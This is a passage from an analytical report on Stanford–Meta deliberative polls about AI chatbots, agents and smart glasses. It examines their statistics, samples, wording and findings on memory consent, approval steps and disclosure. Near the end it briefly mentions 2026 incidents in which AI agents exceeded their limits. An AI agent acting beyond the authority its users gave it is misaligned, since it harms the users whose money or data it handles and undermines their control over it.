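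The effect for national sources is the largest that Chang and colleagues found in Germany, and more than half of it comes from the controls moving the other way. The formula is based on the assumption that, without the forum, the deliberators would have fallen by 0.53 points, as the controls did. That may be right, but the controls started 0.7 points higher. If they happened to answer high the first time and the deliberators low, both groups would tend to drift back towards the middle, and the formula would include both movements in the effect of deliberation.

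For the wearables forum, the lab found that participants and controls had similar views beforehand, but it published no results for the controls afterwards. Its report therefore shows only how the participants' views changed. For example, their average support for letting the user control when AI glasses capture anything rose from 7.95 to 8.59. In 2023 the controls did not move by more than 0.6 points on any proposal in any country, so change that would have happened without the forum is unlikely to explain all of this 0.64-point rise, though it could explain a good part of it.

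The percentage supporting a proposal can also rise because more people form an opinion, without anyone changing their mind. Before the wearables discussions, 41.3% of participants supported glasses that decide what to capture but ask permission first, and afterwards 46.0% did. Opposition also rose, from 29.4% to 32.9%, because the share with no opinion or no answer fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. Among people who gave an opinion, support stayed at about 48%, and the average rating hardly changed.

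### How precise the estimate is

An effect of 0.6 in a sample could be somewhat larger or smaller in the population. Suppose the invented poll had 250 deliberators and 200 controls, and that individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 2.5 points in each group, meaning that people varied a lot in how far they moved. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is then:

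√(2.5²/250 + 2.5²/200) = √(0.025 + 0.03125) ≈ 0.24

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.14 to 1.06. The poll gives good evidence that deliberation raised support for approval before payment, but the increase could be slight or as large as a full point.

This calculation treats the 250 deliberators as 250 independent pieces of evidence, although they talked in groups of ten. If one member tells a convincing story about an agent that bought the wrong flights, all ten may move together. Suppose the correlation between the changes of people in the same group is 0.05. The variance of the deliberators' average then grows by a factor known as the design effect:

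1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

The controls answer alone, so their part of the calculation stays the same. The standard error becomes √(0.025 × 1.45 + 0.03125), or about 0.26, and the result is still significant. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.32, and the confidence interval would just include zero.

Members of the same group seem to shift their opinions in similar ways. In the 2021 student event, Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate each statement as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When a group's average rating was half a point higher, its members' opinions moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on the 0 to 10 scale. Chang and colleagues used ordinary t-tests, which assume each person's opinion changes independently, so some of their results are probably less certain than the asterisks beside them indicate.

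Percentages have their own margin of error. If half of 250 people support a proposal, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/250), or about 6 points either way. Clustering and weighting widen it. With the design effect of 1.45, and weights that add another 30% to the variance, it would be about 8.5 points. If 70% of such a sample support one safeguard and 75% support another, a company choosing between them has only weak evidence that the second has more public support.

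### Many proposals, many tests

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a forum puts 19 proposals to people in five countries, researchers who test each proposal in each country run 95 tests. Even if deliberation had no effect, they would expect about five significant results (95 × 0.05 = 4.75).

Chang and colleagues compared deliberators with controls on 36 proposals in four countries, for a total of 144 tests. They found 30 significant differences, where chance alone would be expected to produce about seven. Ten of the 30 were also significant at the stricter 1% level, where chance would produce one or two. The forum clearly changed some opinions, but significance levels alone can't show which of the weaker results are due to chance.

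A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flukes among the results researchers declare significant. The June 2026 report labels its comparisons between education groups as corrected this way, but not its main results on opinion change. Organisers can also name a few main proposals in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

Tests also miss real effects. With a standard error of 0.24, a true effect of 0.3 would reach significance only about one time in four. In 2023 there were eleven significant effects in Spain and four in the United States, but this does not show that Americans were harder to persuade. That claim would require a direct test of the difference between the two countries.

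### What the design cannot separate

Deliberators read a briefing, heard experts and talked with strangers, while the control group did none of these things. Difference-in-differences therefore measures the combined effect of all three. If support for approval steps rises, the cause could be a paragraph in the briefing or one persuasive expert, and the group discussion may have added nothing.

The package can also include things the organisers did not plan. Between the two surveys, the share of American participants who had ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and it also rose in the other three countries. Some participants evidently tried the technology, which is a reasonable way to prepare, but their new opinions may owe more to using a chatbot than to the forum.

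Using discussion transcripts, Goyal and colleagues found that even participants who said nothing about a proposal tended to move in the direction their group favoured, and more so when speakers backed their positions with examples. They warn against concluding that the discussion caused these shifts, because the briefing may have changed people's minds before anyone spoke.

Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including the 2023 forum, one-to-one with an AI chatbot for about ten minutes. Opinions tended to shift in the same directions as they had in the polls, while people who chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern. Those who discussed the proposals had neither a group nor an expert panel, which suggests that the arguments account for some of the movement in deliberative polls. But the chatbot conversations did not bring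 Democrats and Republicans closer together, as the polls had done. Meeting other people may therefore contribute something that arguments alone do not, though the chatbot study and the polls differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A more direct test would add a third group that reads the briefing and then answers the second survey without discussion. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments, published in 2010 and 2022, that similarly separated parts of the method. The distinction also matters in practice to a company, because if the briefing accounts for most of the effect, a clear explanation on the settings page might give users much of what participants gained in a weekend.

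### Who drops out and who never joins

In 2023 only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Groups that were alike when randomly assigned will not stay alike if people leave them at different rates and for different reasons. A busy parent, for example, might have time for a questionnaire but not for a weekend forum.

The German sample shows signs of this. German deliberators and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals in the first survey, when chance would produce about two such differences. Brazil had three, Spain two and the United States one. Chang and colleagues point out that the gaps were small, none much above one point, and that the groups were generally on the same side. The formula subtracts any initial gap, but it cannot correct for a tendency to change differently afterwards. People who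 want to spend a weekend discussing AI may be more open to persuasion about it.

Organisers could send the second survey to everyone they invited, including people who never came, and compare them with the controls. This would preserve the random assignment but make the measured effect smaller. If the forum moves those who attend by 0.6 points and only 39% attend, the average effect across everyone invited is about 0.23, which a poll of this size could easily miss. In 2023 the second survey went only to the controls and to invited people who had attended.

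*Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) describes a three-week online deliberation in Singapore. The 2,006 people who answered the first survey were representative of the population in gender, ethnicity, housing, age, education and income. The 510 who went on to deliberate were not fully representative, although the researchers wrote to under-represented groups and paid each participant 50 Singapore dollars.

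Other people are missing from the figures entirely. An online panel misses those who are rarely online, and a video discussion also requires a good connection, a working microphone and a quiet place. This gap matters for a forum on agents because people who find websites difficult might gain the most from an agent that uses websites for them, and might also find it hardest to notice when the agent has made a mistake.

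### How wording affects the answers

Both groups answer the same questions twice, so a slanted question affects all four averages. Much of the slant cancels out when researchers subtract the averages, but it remains in the final percentages. For example, a proposal in the 2023 survey said that chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", which assumes the benefit. The change in support for this proposal may be a fair measure of deliberation's effect, even though the level of support is too high.

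Confusion over answer scales can do more damage, because it can make the public appear to hold the opposite view. Chang and colleagues list average ratings of about 2.2 to 2.6 out of 10 for the proposal that a chatbot should inform users that they are interacting with a bot. Taken literally, these ratings mean that people in all four countries strongly opposed disclosure. Yet after deliberating, participants rated humanlike chatbots about three to four points lower when users would not be informed than when they would. The disclosure question probably had a different set of answers from the rest, although the report describes it as a 0 to 10 rating.

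The wearables survey shows how wording could affect answers about approval steps. After deliberating, 46.0% of participants supported a proposal for the glasses to "interrupt my experience to ask me for permission first", while 85.5% supported one in which the user controls the processing and directs each capture. Participants may prefer giving orders to answering requests, but the word "interrupt" may also have lowered support for the first proposal. Organisers could test the effect of the wording by giving half the sample a version in which the glasses "check with me first".

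## The 2024 deliberative poll on AI agents in five countries

When Meta published the results of its 2023 chatbot forum, Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, promised a similar forum in several more countries. Meta and Stanford held it in October 2024, on AI agents rather than chatbots. Meta (2024) said it chose India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to include regions that had been underrepresented in discussions about AI. In all, 887 people deliberated on nineteen proposals, and a control group of 1,033 answered the surveys without deliberating.

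The organisers recruited each country's sample separately, and participants talked only with people from their own country. In their April 2025 report on the forum, Chang and colleagues therefore describe it as five independent deliberations. Each country had an average of 177 deliberators, less than half the 2023 average.

### What "agent" meant to the participants

Chang and colleagues defined an AI agent as a type of AI that responds to written or verbal prompts "by performing actions for you, or on your behalf". The agent that buys running shoes fits this definition. But Meta had announced the topic as "AI agents and chatbots", and many of the proposals could apply to either. A chatbot can also remember earlier conversations, ask what the user means and adjust its tone to the user's mood. Someone who had only used ChatGPT could therefore answer questions about these features while imagining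 an improved chatbot rather than an agent.

Most participants probably had little else to base their views on. Chang and colleagues wrote that users had only "begun to explore" agents, so few people in any of the five countries are likely to have used one to buy or book something.

Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, which houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, summarised the nineteen proposals in a research brief, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. None of the proposals it describes is about spending money or approving an action before it becomes final. The forum is therefore better evidence on what participants would let an agent remember, notice and suggest than on what they would let it do. The industry-wide forum a year later started from a broader question, "How should AI agents be used?", according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide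 Forum on AI Agents*.

### What participants preferred

The table lists the main preferences. All come from CDDRL except the last, which comes from Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*.

| Subject | What participants preferred | What they liked less |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the user's behaviour and preferences | The user makes an active choice | The agent remembers by default, or asks only once |
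| Completing tasks | The agent is open about the tasks it completes | The agent completes tasks without making this clear |
| Unclear requests | The agent asks clarifying questions before it produces anything | The agent goes straight to an answer |
| Emotional cues and human-like replies | The agent informs the user that it is responding to such cues | The agent responds to them without saying so |
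| Help with the user's relationships | The other person knows about it | The other person does not know |
| Culture | The agent is adapted to the country or region | The agent is the same everywhere |

These are rankings, so an option can come second and still have majority support. Participants also wanted agents to remind them that personalisation is available, and wanted users to learn about AI before using it.

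### Consent to being remembered

The proposals on memory produced the most useful result for designers, because participants compared several ways of asking for consent. They preferred to keep making choices rather than have the agent ask once, as many apps do for permissions.

In the shoe example, an agent that asks once would request permission at the first order to remember the user's size, and would not ask again. Under active choice, the user might let it keep shoe sizes but not pharmacy orders, and could change this after an illness. A single "yes" at the first order can't cover these choices, because users don't yet know what they will later want the agent to forget.

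Results from India give some idea of how much deliberation strengthened this view. *Deliberating AI in India*, a conference abstract by Serban, reports that support for letting users select and update their data settings rose by 17.9% (presumably percentage points), more than for any other proposal. The abstract does not name Meta or give a date, but it describes a "Community Forum", Meta's name for these events, and the proposals match, so this is almost certainly the Indian part of the October 2024 forum.

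A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Serban does not compare it with the change in the control group, though, so some of it might have happened without the event. Some may also come from people who had no opinion beforehand, as in the wearables forum.

The organisers have worded the finding on memory in two ways. In the joint announcement, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants support agents that remember conversations "especially if" there is transparency and user control. On Meta's own page, they support such agents "as long as" those safeguards are in place. The first wording implies that people would accept memory without the safeguards but prefer it with them, so a company could switch memory on by default and add a settings page. Under the second, support depends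 on the safeguards, and a company that left them out could not claim public support for memory. Participants' preference for active choice over defaults fits the second wording better.

Neither wording shows how many people would use the controls. If few do, the default will determine what the agent remembers about most users, and participants ranked remembering by default below having users actively choose.

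### Taking the initiative

Deliberation made participants more comfortable with proactive agents, which offer help before anyone asks. After deliberating, fewer people agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. In India, support for AI that nudges its users grew significantly, but support for autonomous agents fell where transparency was not ensured.

These two results are compatible because an agent can be proactive without being autonomous. An agent that notices its user's shoes are a year old and suggests a new pair has taken the initiative but left the decision to the user, while one that orders the pair has made the decision itself. Participants could welcome the first and have doubts about the second, so a company would be wrong to cite the growing support for proactive agents as support for autonomous ones.

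The safeguard participants wanted for completed tasks was also fairly light. An agent can be open about a task just by sending a message that the shoes are on their way. On Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, this is enough for an observer, who reads the activity log, but an approver would want to be asked first. The result suggests that people object to agents acting without telling them, but it does not show whether they would accept an agent that spends their money and reports it promptly.

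Clarifying questions come before any approval step and keep an agent from making wrong assumptions, but they don't restrict what it does. An agent that asks which of two shoe sizes its user wants before it searches may save the user from having to return the shoes, but it could then pay without asking anything further. Support for clarifying questions therefore doesn't imply support for an approval step at the checkout.

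### Emotional cues and other people

The summaries seem to disagree about human-like agents. The joint announcement describes participants as "in favor of human-like AI agents that can respond to emotional cues". CDDRL emphasises that participants wanted to be told when an agent was doing this. Serban found Indian participants more cautious about human-like interaction and relationships than about personalisation. Before deliberating, they were least excited about using AI for social interaction.

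All three can be true, since people may like an agent that notices they are in a hurry and keeps its answers short, want it to be open about this, and still not want its company. Approval of the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI fell during the forum, which fits this reading. In the 2023 forum, participants had also rated human-like chatbots much lower when users would not be told. The announcement misleads mainly by leaving the condition out of that finding, although it says separately that participants favoured transparency and user control on every topic.

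Help with relationships involves someone who never chose to use an agent. A user might ask for advice before a difficult conversation with his sister, or have the agent write to her. Participants found this kind of help more acceptable if the other person knew about it. They could imagine being either person, which is an advantage over asking only a product's customers what they want.

People can know that an agent was used without agreeing to it. If the brother tells his sister that an agent helped with his message, he has met the condition, even if she would rather he hadn't used one. The result supports disclosure to the people an agent deals with, but it leaves open whether they should be able to refuse.

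### Five countries, compared

In its 2026 report on wearables, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published one measure for each of the five countries, the share of participants who thought generative AI had positive impacts on their lives. This measure combines three questions, about everyday life, work and personal life.

| Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
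| Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |

The lab's table covers only the deliberators, so none of these changes can be marked as larger than the control group's. (India's change differs by 0.1 from a simple subtraction, presumably because of rounding.)

A simple average of the five countries would show a rise of about 9 points, which is close to the change in Saudi Arabia but far from the change in South Africa. An average weighted by population would mostly reflect India, which has more than three times as many people as the other four countries together.

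South Africa stands out for both its starting point and how little its deliberators' views changed. Nigerians and South Africans probably both deliberated in English, since the forum's other languages were Hindi, Turkish and Arabic. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between them, but chance might. If each country had 177 deliberators and a quarter of them switched to or from a positive view between the surveys, the standard error of the difference between the two countries' changes would be about 5 points. The actual difference, 10.4 points, is on the edge of statistical significance even before allowing for members of the same small group moving together.

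The difference in level is more reliable. After deliberating, 63.8% of South Africans saw positive impacts, about 25 points below the Nigerian share and much closer to the 61.0% of German participants in 2023. Meta had presented the forum as a way to bring in the Global South, but views within the Global South differed on this measure.

National percentages on any one proposal are also fairly rough. In a sample of 177, a proposal with 50% support has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If clustering and weighting have the same effect as in the earlier example, the margin grows to about 10. To justify different default settings for Turkey and Saudi Arabia, a company would need larger differences between their results than most deliberative polls produce.

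### Why participants became more enthusiastic

The lab's 2026 report also gives the share of participants who saw positive impacts for the four countries of the 2023 forum and for the American forum on wearables. The share rose in all ten samples. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen about one time in a thousand. Taking part, or perhaps just answering the same questions twice, makes people more positive about AI.

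One possibility is that participants learned what AI can do. They improved on some factual questions. After the weekend, more of them agreed that agents help people to be creative and save companies time and resources, but fewer agreed that AI would make people less lonely. If the weekend had only put them in a good mood, agreement that AI would make people less lonely should have risen too.

But participants learned less about what goes wrong with AI. According to CDDRL, the more technical aspects, such as hallucination, remained difficult. An agent that hallucinates might invent a shop's returns policy and then buy shoes that can't be returned. People who don't understand that an agent can be confidently wrong will tend to overestimate it, and may want fewer safeguards than they otherwise would.

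Participants also reported using AI more. In Turkey, the share who said they had ever used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%, so almost half of those who had first said they had never used it changed their answer. CDDRL takes this as evidence that participants wanted to learn more for themselves. Some may have tried a chatbot out of curiosity, but others may have learned from the briefing that something already on their phone counted as AI, and so answered differently without having used AI any more than before.

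Trying a chatbot for the first time may have impressed people, but it is poor evidence of an agent's reliability, since an agent that gets one purchase in twenty wrong will usually get the first one right. It also would not have shown people what it is like to let an agent handle a payment.

It is harder to rule out that the materials influenced participants' answers. Participants received a list of costs and benefits for the proposals, so the briefing was not one-sided. However, the forum's guiding question was how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", not whether they should. A participant who preferred agents that wait for instructions could oppose individual proposals, but the discussion would still be about how agents should be proactive.

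Some of the changes in belief also suggest that the materials influenced participants. Few of them could have known from experience whether agents were saving many companies time and money. If more of them believed this after the forum, they most likely got the idea from the briefing, the experts or other members of their group. People can judge for themselves whether agents are intrusive, so a change on that question is better evidence that they had thought it through.

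The South African results suggest that the briefing materials don't fully explain why participants elsewhere became more positive, since South Africans discussed the same proposals and their views hardly improved. They may have been more sceptical of the briefing, or their groups may have raised problems that others did not. Transcripts could help distinguish between these explanations, and CDDRL mentions future reports on participants' arguments. Meta is also supporting independent researchers who will analyse data from its forums.

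A third survey some months later would show whether the enthusiasm lasted. The lab has announced calls to tell participants from every Meta forum since 2022 what came of their input. It could also use the calls to ask whether participants still use AI and what mistakes it has made for them.

### Who the 887 people were

The organisers use "representative" loosely. CDDRL calls the samples representative of the general population of the five countries, but its description of the method makes this claim only for gender. Meta also lists a "representative sample" of 887, and describes the forum as feedback from "Meta's users". A sample that resembles the general population may not resemble Meta's users.

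CDDRL has better support for its claim that the forum's deliberators and controls were similar in their demographics and attitudes to AI. This similarity makes the comparison between the two groups fairer than it was in Germany in 2023. It helps to show how deliberation affected the participants, but not how closely they resemble their country's population.

Large majorities of participants had used AI before the forum. In countries such as Nigeria and India, where many people are not online, this suggests that participants had much more experience with AI than the general population. The forum's four languages narrowed the sample further, since people who speak only Tamil, Hausa or Zulu could not have taken part.

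Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, acknowledge that the Stanford platform can exclude people with limited technical skills or with impairments that the software does not accommodate. They suggest stipends, which participants could spend on a faster connection, childcare or a quiet room. They also cite an experiment in Nepal in which people used the platform with audio alone. The results mostly matched those of face-to-face deliberation, so organisers may not need video where connections are poor. Neither measure would help people without a device or a signal.

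Even people who can get online may not turn up. Gelauff and colleagues note that attendance may be less predictable for an online event because it is easier to agree to. Serban reports that in India 1,068 people answered the first survey, 570 were in the treatment and control groups, and 271 "completed the post-survey after deliberation".

It is unclear how many people in India dropped out at each stage. The 271 may have been the deliberators and the other 299 the controls, in which case 47% of those surveyed never entered either group. Or 570 people may have entered the two groups and more than half of them never finished. The first reading seems more likely because it gives India slightly more controls than deliberators, as in the forum overall. Even so, the people who went on to deliberate may have been more interested in AI than the hundreds who did not.

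How much a skewed sample matters depends on whether the skewed characteristic affects opinions. Gender is the only characteristic on which CDDRL claims a representative sample, but it had no significant or consistent effect on how participants rated the proposals, so the results would have been much the same with too many men. In India, Serban found that age was a significant factor in people's opinions. Older Indians were probably less likely to join a video discussion about AI, and if so, the Indian results lean towards the views of the young.

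## The 2025 industry-wide deliberative poll in the United States and India

The 2024 forum dealt mainly with what agents should remember, notice and suggest. At the Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed which tasks they would hand over to an agent, and with what safeguards.

### Six companies and one convener

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened the forum, initially with Meta, PayPal, the software company Oracle, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined later. Most of these companies stand to gain if agents do more, and the lab was open about the commercial purpose. Its first announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, listed better "product market fit" among the aims, along with trust, legitimacy and support for industry standards.

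Having six sponsors makes it harder for any one company to steer the agenda towards its own product, but it protects less against an interest all six share, such as avoiding refunds for an agent's mistakes. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026), which treats the forums as a source of guidance, names accountability as one of three themes for discussion, along with transparency and trustworthiness. Stanford and Meta have reported findings on transparency and trust, but none on who should pay when an agent gets something wrong.

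Several outside groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab names the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, and academics from Ashoka University and an institute of technology in Jodhpur. The Indian academics could notice examples that made sense only to Americans. The Collective Intelligence Project was less of an outsider because it also advised the forum and ran a parallel global survey whose results the organisers planned to use. Some reviewers also served as experts who answered participants' questions.

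### What Stanford and Meta have published

The lab promised at the start to make the findings public and hold webinars about them. Stanford and Meta have each published a short prose summary. Neither includes the wording of the proposals, the percentages in favour before and after, the number of participants from each country, or any control group results. Meta refers readers to a results report from the lab, and the lab invites anyone who wants a full briefing to contact Alice Siu. The lab did publish American results for every proposal in the wearables forum, held the same month.

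Without figures, readers can't tell whether "favor" means 55% or 85% of participants. "Caution" about medical tasks could mean that most people opposed them, or that the average rating was slightly lower than for shopping. The findings are best read as a description of participants' views after deliberating, because they don't show how much of this caution people already had and how much came from the deliberation.

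In its report on wearables, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab almost certainly attributes one percentage to the wrong group of people. It writes that 47.2% of Americans in the Industry-Wide Forum saw positive impacts from AI after deliberating, but it lists the wearables forum as the source of the 2025 figures.

### How risk and safeguards combine

Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as approval before an action becomes final. Their acceptance therefore seems to depend on both the task and the safeguard.

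The summaries do not show how the two combine, which matters for design. Both invented sets of 0-to-10 ratings below fit what Stanford and Meta report.

| Invented ratings | Without approval | With approval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: reordering shoes | 7.0 | 7.3 | +0.3 |
| Version A: moving savings | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
| Version B: reordering shoes | 7.0 | 8.0 | +1.0 |
| Version B: moving savings | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |

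In version A, approval makes ten times as much difference to savings as to shoes, and it turns opposition into support. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as the difference between the two gains, 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7. A developer could reasonably keep approval steps for risky tasks and drop them for the rest.

In version B the interaction is zero, so people value approval as much for shoes as for savings. Even with approval, they would rather the agent stayed away from their savings. If version B is right, a developer should require approval everywhere or nowhere, depending on how much of a nuisance it is, and should not offer the savings feature by default. Companies have a reason to prefer version A, which would let them enter medicine and finance by adding a confirmation screen.

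The source of this result is also somewhat unclear. The lab writes that participants indicated this openness "in deliberation", which may mean that they said so in their small groups, not that they gave higher ratings in the survey. If someone in most groups said "only if I can approve it first", designers know that people came up with this condition for trust themselves, but not how many share it.

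The wearables forum considered a comparable choice. After deliberating, 16.0% of Americans supported glasses that decide by themselves when to capture something, while 46.0% supported glasses that ask first. The average rating was 2.4 for the first option, which is clear opposition, and 5.6 for the second, slightly above the midpoint.

Participants in that forum also described exceptions. Some wanted the glasses to switch themselves on and record in an emergency, because waiting for permission was part of the danger. Others pointed out that glasses that interpret the surroundings for a disabled wearer would be tiresome if they kept asking for permission. A rule that an agent should always seek more approval as the risk rises would not suit emergencies, when the risk is high but these participants wanted the device to ask less.

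### A prescription and a plane ticket

Meta reports that participants supported agents that automate repetitive tasks but were cautious about using them for complex, high-risk medical ones. Reordering blood-pressure tablets every month is both repetitive and medical, so it is unclear how participants would have classified it.

Suppose an agent orders a man's medication, and one month the pharmacy has only tablets of twice the usual strength. The forum gives the developer good reason to make the agent ask him before it orders them. But he can probably judge the price better than the dose. If he presses "yes", he has consented to the order, but he still needs a pharmacist to tell him whether it is safe.

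His approval also comes too late to protect his privacy, since the agent may already have told three pharmacies which medicines he takes. Stanford refers to safeguards around "privacy or user control", while Meta refers to "privacy and user controls", so it is unclear whether participants would have been satisfied with either kind or wanted both.

If the man is in hospital and cannot answer, an agent that waits for him could leave him without tablets when he gets home. An approval step needs a rule for what the agent does when the user doesn't respond. The agent could cancel the order, keep waiting, ask a relative, or order the usual strength from another pharmacy. Neither summary covers which of these options participants would want.

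The same problem arises with payments. Suppose a woman asks an agent one evening to book her a flight to Delhi for less than £600, and at three in the morning it finds a seat for £540. Meta describes the safeguard as "final approval", which suggests that she should approve this seat at this price. The agent would then have to wait for her answer and might lose the fare. But some participants might have thought that her original instruction, with its price limit, was enough approval.

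AP2 has one procedure for when the user is present and another for when the user has given the agent authority in advance. A company could cite the forum to support the first, but citing it to support the second would go beyond what Stanford or Meta has reported.

The forum also leaves open how large a payment must be before it counts as high-risk. Reversing the earlier calculation about shoes shows that the threshold depends on how much of a nuisance approval is and how far it reduces mistakes. A shopper who puts the nuisance of each approval at £1, and believes that approval makes a wrong purchase four percentage points less likely, should want it whenever a mistake would cost her more than £25 (£1 ÷ 0.04). If she approves most baskets without reading them, so that approval makes a mistake only one point less likely, the threshold rises to £100. If approval takes a fingerprint and she puts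 the nuisance at only 10p, the £25 threshold drops to £2.50.

A developer would need to limit an agent's total spending as well as the size of each purchase. Otherwise, an agent that may spend up to £25 per purchase without asking could make twenty purchases of £20, spending £400 of the user's money without approval.

Someone also has to decide which tasks are risky. A developer could draw up a list, a regulator could impose one, users could set their own, or the agent could judge each task as it arises. Letting the agent judge is the most flexible option, but Feng and colleagues doubt that agents can reliably recognise consequential actions.

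After deliberating, between 16% and 20% of Americans in the wearables forum supported letting the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses, depending on whether the setting was public, private, or a workplace or school. Support for letting companies decide was 24% for public settings and 15% for private ones. Support for letting people decide for themselves was much higher, at 68% for public settings and 84% for private ones. Rules for wearing glasses are not the same as judgements about a payment, but these figures give developers reason to doubt that users will accept a list of risky tasks written by the developer or the agent.

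### Asking about culture instead of guessing

Participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture over agents that behave the same everywhere. According to Meta, they wanted users to tell the agent their cultural preferences directly, rather than have it infer them from location or language.

The preference is sensible, because location and language are poor guides. An agent ordering dinner for eight guests in Bengaluru might go by location and choose South Indian food for a family that has just moved from Punjab. It would learn almost nothing from the language of a request in English, which people in both countries use. A wrong guess could also offend more than an ordinary mistake, since it implies a judgement about who the user is.

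Asking also requires some inference, because the agent must first identify what to ask about. An agent that has never encountered a rule against eating onion and garlic will not ask whether a guest follows it. A developer might have the agent use inference only to suggest questions, such as whether any guests are vegetarian. Participants might well accept this approach, though it falls between the two options Meta describes.

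The agent also has to remember the answer or ask again next time. A record that someone keeps halal or fasts on certain days can reveal their religion, so cultural tailoring raises the question of memory again. Participants in 2024 wanted users to make active choices about what agents remember.

It is also unclear whose norms should count. When an agent writes to a user's future parents-in-law, the parents-in-law's expectations matter at least as much as the user's, and the user may not know them. In other cases, the user knows what they want but has no right to it. If a landlord tells an agent to ignore tenants of a particular caste or religion, the agent should refuse, even though direct input has made the landlord's wishes clear.

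### Knowing that the other party is an agent

Meta also reports that participants consistently prioritized knowing when they are interacting with an AI agent. People who give an agent a task already know what it is, so disclosure matters most when the agent belongs to someone else, such as a company whose agent answers complaints or a stranger whose agent phones a restaurant to book a table.

In the restaurant example, the waiter who answers the phone chose neither the agent nor its settings. He might speak differently to a machine, or might not want it to record him. He can decide how to respond if the agent identifies itself at the start of the call, but if it does so only when asked, he first has to suspect that he is talking to a machine. The summaries do not specify whether participants preferred disclosure at the start or on request, or whether they thought the diner or the developer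 should be responsible for it.

Disclosure can also disadvantage the user. Someone who relies on an agent to make calls because of a speech impairment may be unable to reach restaurants that hang up on machines. This does not refute the case for disclosure, but it is a reason to ask participants what the other party should be allowed to do after learning that the caller is an agent.

### India and the United States

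Meta says people in both countries wanted cultural tailoring. It attributes the other findings only to participants in general, so participants in the two countries may have agreed on approval steps, or those in one country may have wanted them much more than those in the other.

The Indian and American results could plausibly differ widely. By the end of the 2024 forum, 83.1% of Indian participants saw positive impacts from AI in their lives, compared with 47.2% of Americans in the wearables forum a year later. The forums differed in year and subject, but the 36-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Indians might therefore be more willing to let an agent act, or they might be just as protective of their money as Americans but expect more benefit from AI.

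The closest available comparison is the wearables forum, which covered the same two countries with different participants. In both countries, support was highest for letting users control when the device processes and captures their surroundings. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that Indians slightly preferred governments to decide how people may use wearables in public, while Americans preferred to leave it to individuals. Americans wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules, with 80.4% in favour after deliberation, while Indians also saw a significant role for government there.

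Support among American participants for having no rules in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3% during the forum. They seem to have wanted people to make their own choices within some limits, but many distrusted the government's motives and doubted its competence to set those limits.

If the same pattern holds for agents, a company could offer similar approval steps in both countries, but people in each would have different expectations about who decides whether users may turn those steps off. The payment amount that triggers approval would also have to differ, since the same sum is a much larger share of a typical income in India.

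### Compared with the 2024 poll

| | October 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Meta and Stanford | Stanford with six companies |
| Countries | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | India, United States |
| Deliberators | 887 | 503 |
| Main subjects | Memory, initiative, human-like behaviour | Suitable tasks, safeguards, user control |
| Agents acting for users | Agents should be open about the tasks they complete | Riskier tasks are more acceptable with approval or privacy safeguards |
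| Disclosure | Users should know when an agent responds to emotional cues | People should know when they are dealing with an agent |
| Culture | Agents should suit the country or region | Agents should ask users about their norms |

Before the 2025 forum, Siu wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* that people in the lab's earlier deliberations on chatbots and agents were open to various uses as long as they were properly informed. In 2025, participants also wanted to be able to stop the agent during medical and financial tasks.

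The public may seem more demanding in 2025 only because the organisers changed the questions. None of the 2024 proposals that CDDRL describes is about approving a payment, so participants that year may have wanted approval steps just as much. India is the only country that took part in both years, and even there, a claim about change would require figures from both samples on identical questions.

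Participants in both polls, however, consistently preferred agents that ask over agents that assume, whether the issue was memory, unclear requests, cultural norms or risky actions. Each preference is reasonable, but together they could make an agent exhausting to use. To order the dinner in Bengaluru, it might have to ask what "something light" means, whether the guests have dietary rules, whether it may remember the answer, and whether to pay. People who rate such proposals one at a time don't have to decide how many questions they would accept for a single task.

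### After November 2025

The forum took place months before the agent incidents of 2026, which matters particularly for the finding on safeguards. An approval step makes a risky task more acceptable only to people who believe the agent will wait for approval. After reading about agents that exceeded their limits, some people might want approval for many more tasks, while others might decide that no approval step would make them trust an agent with their savings.

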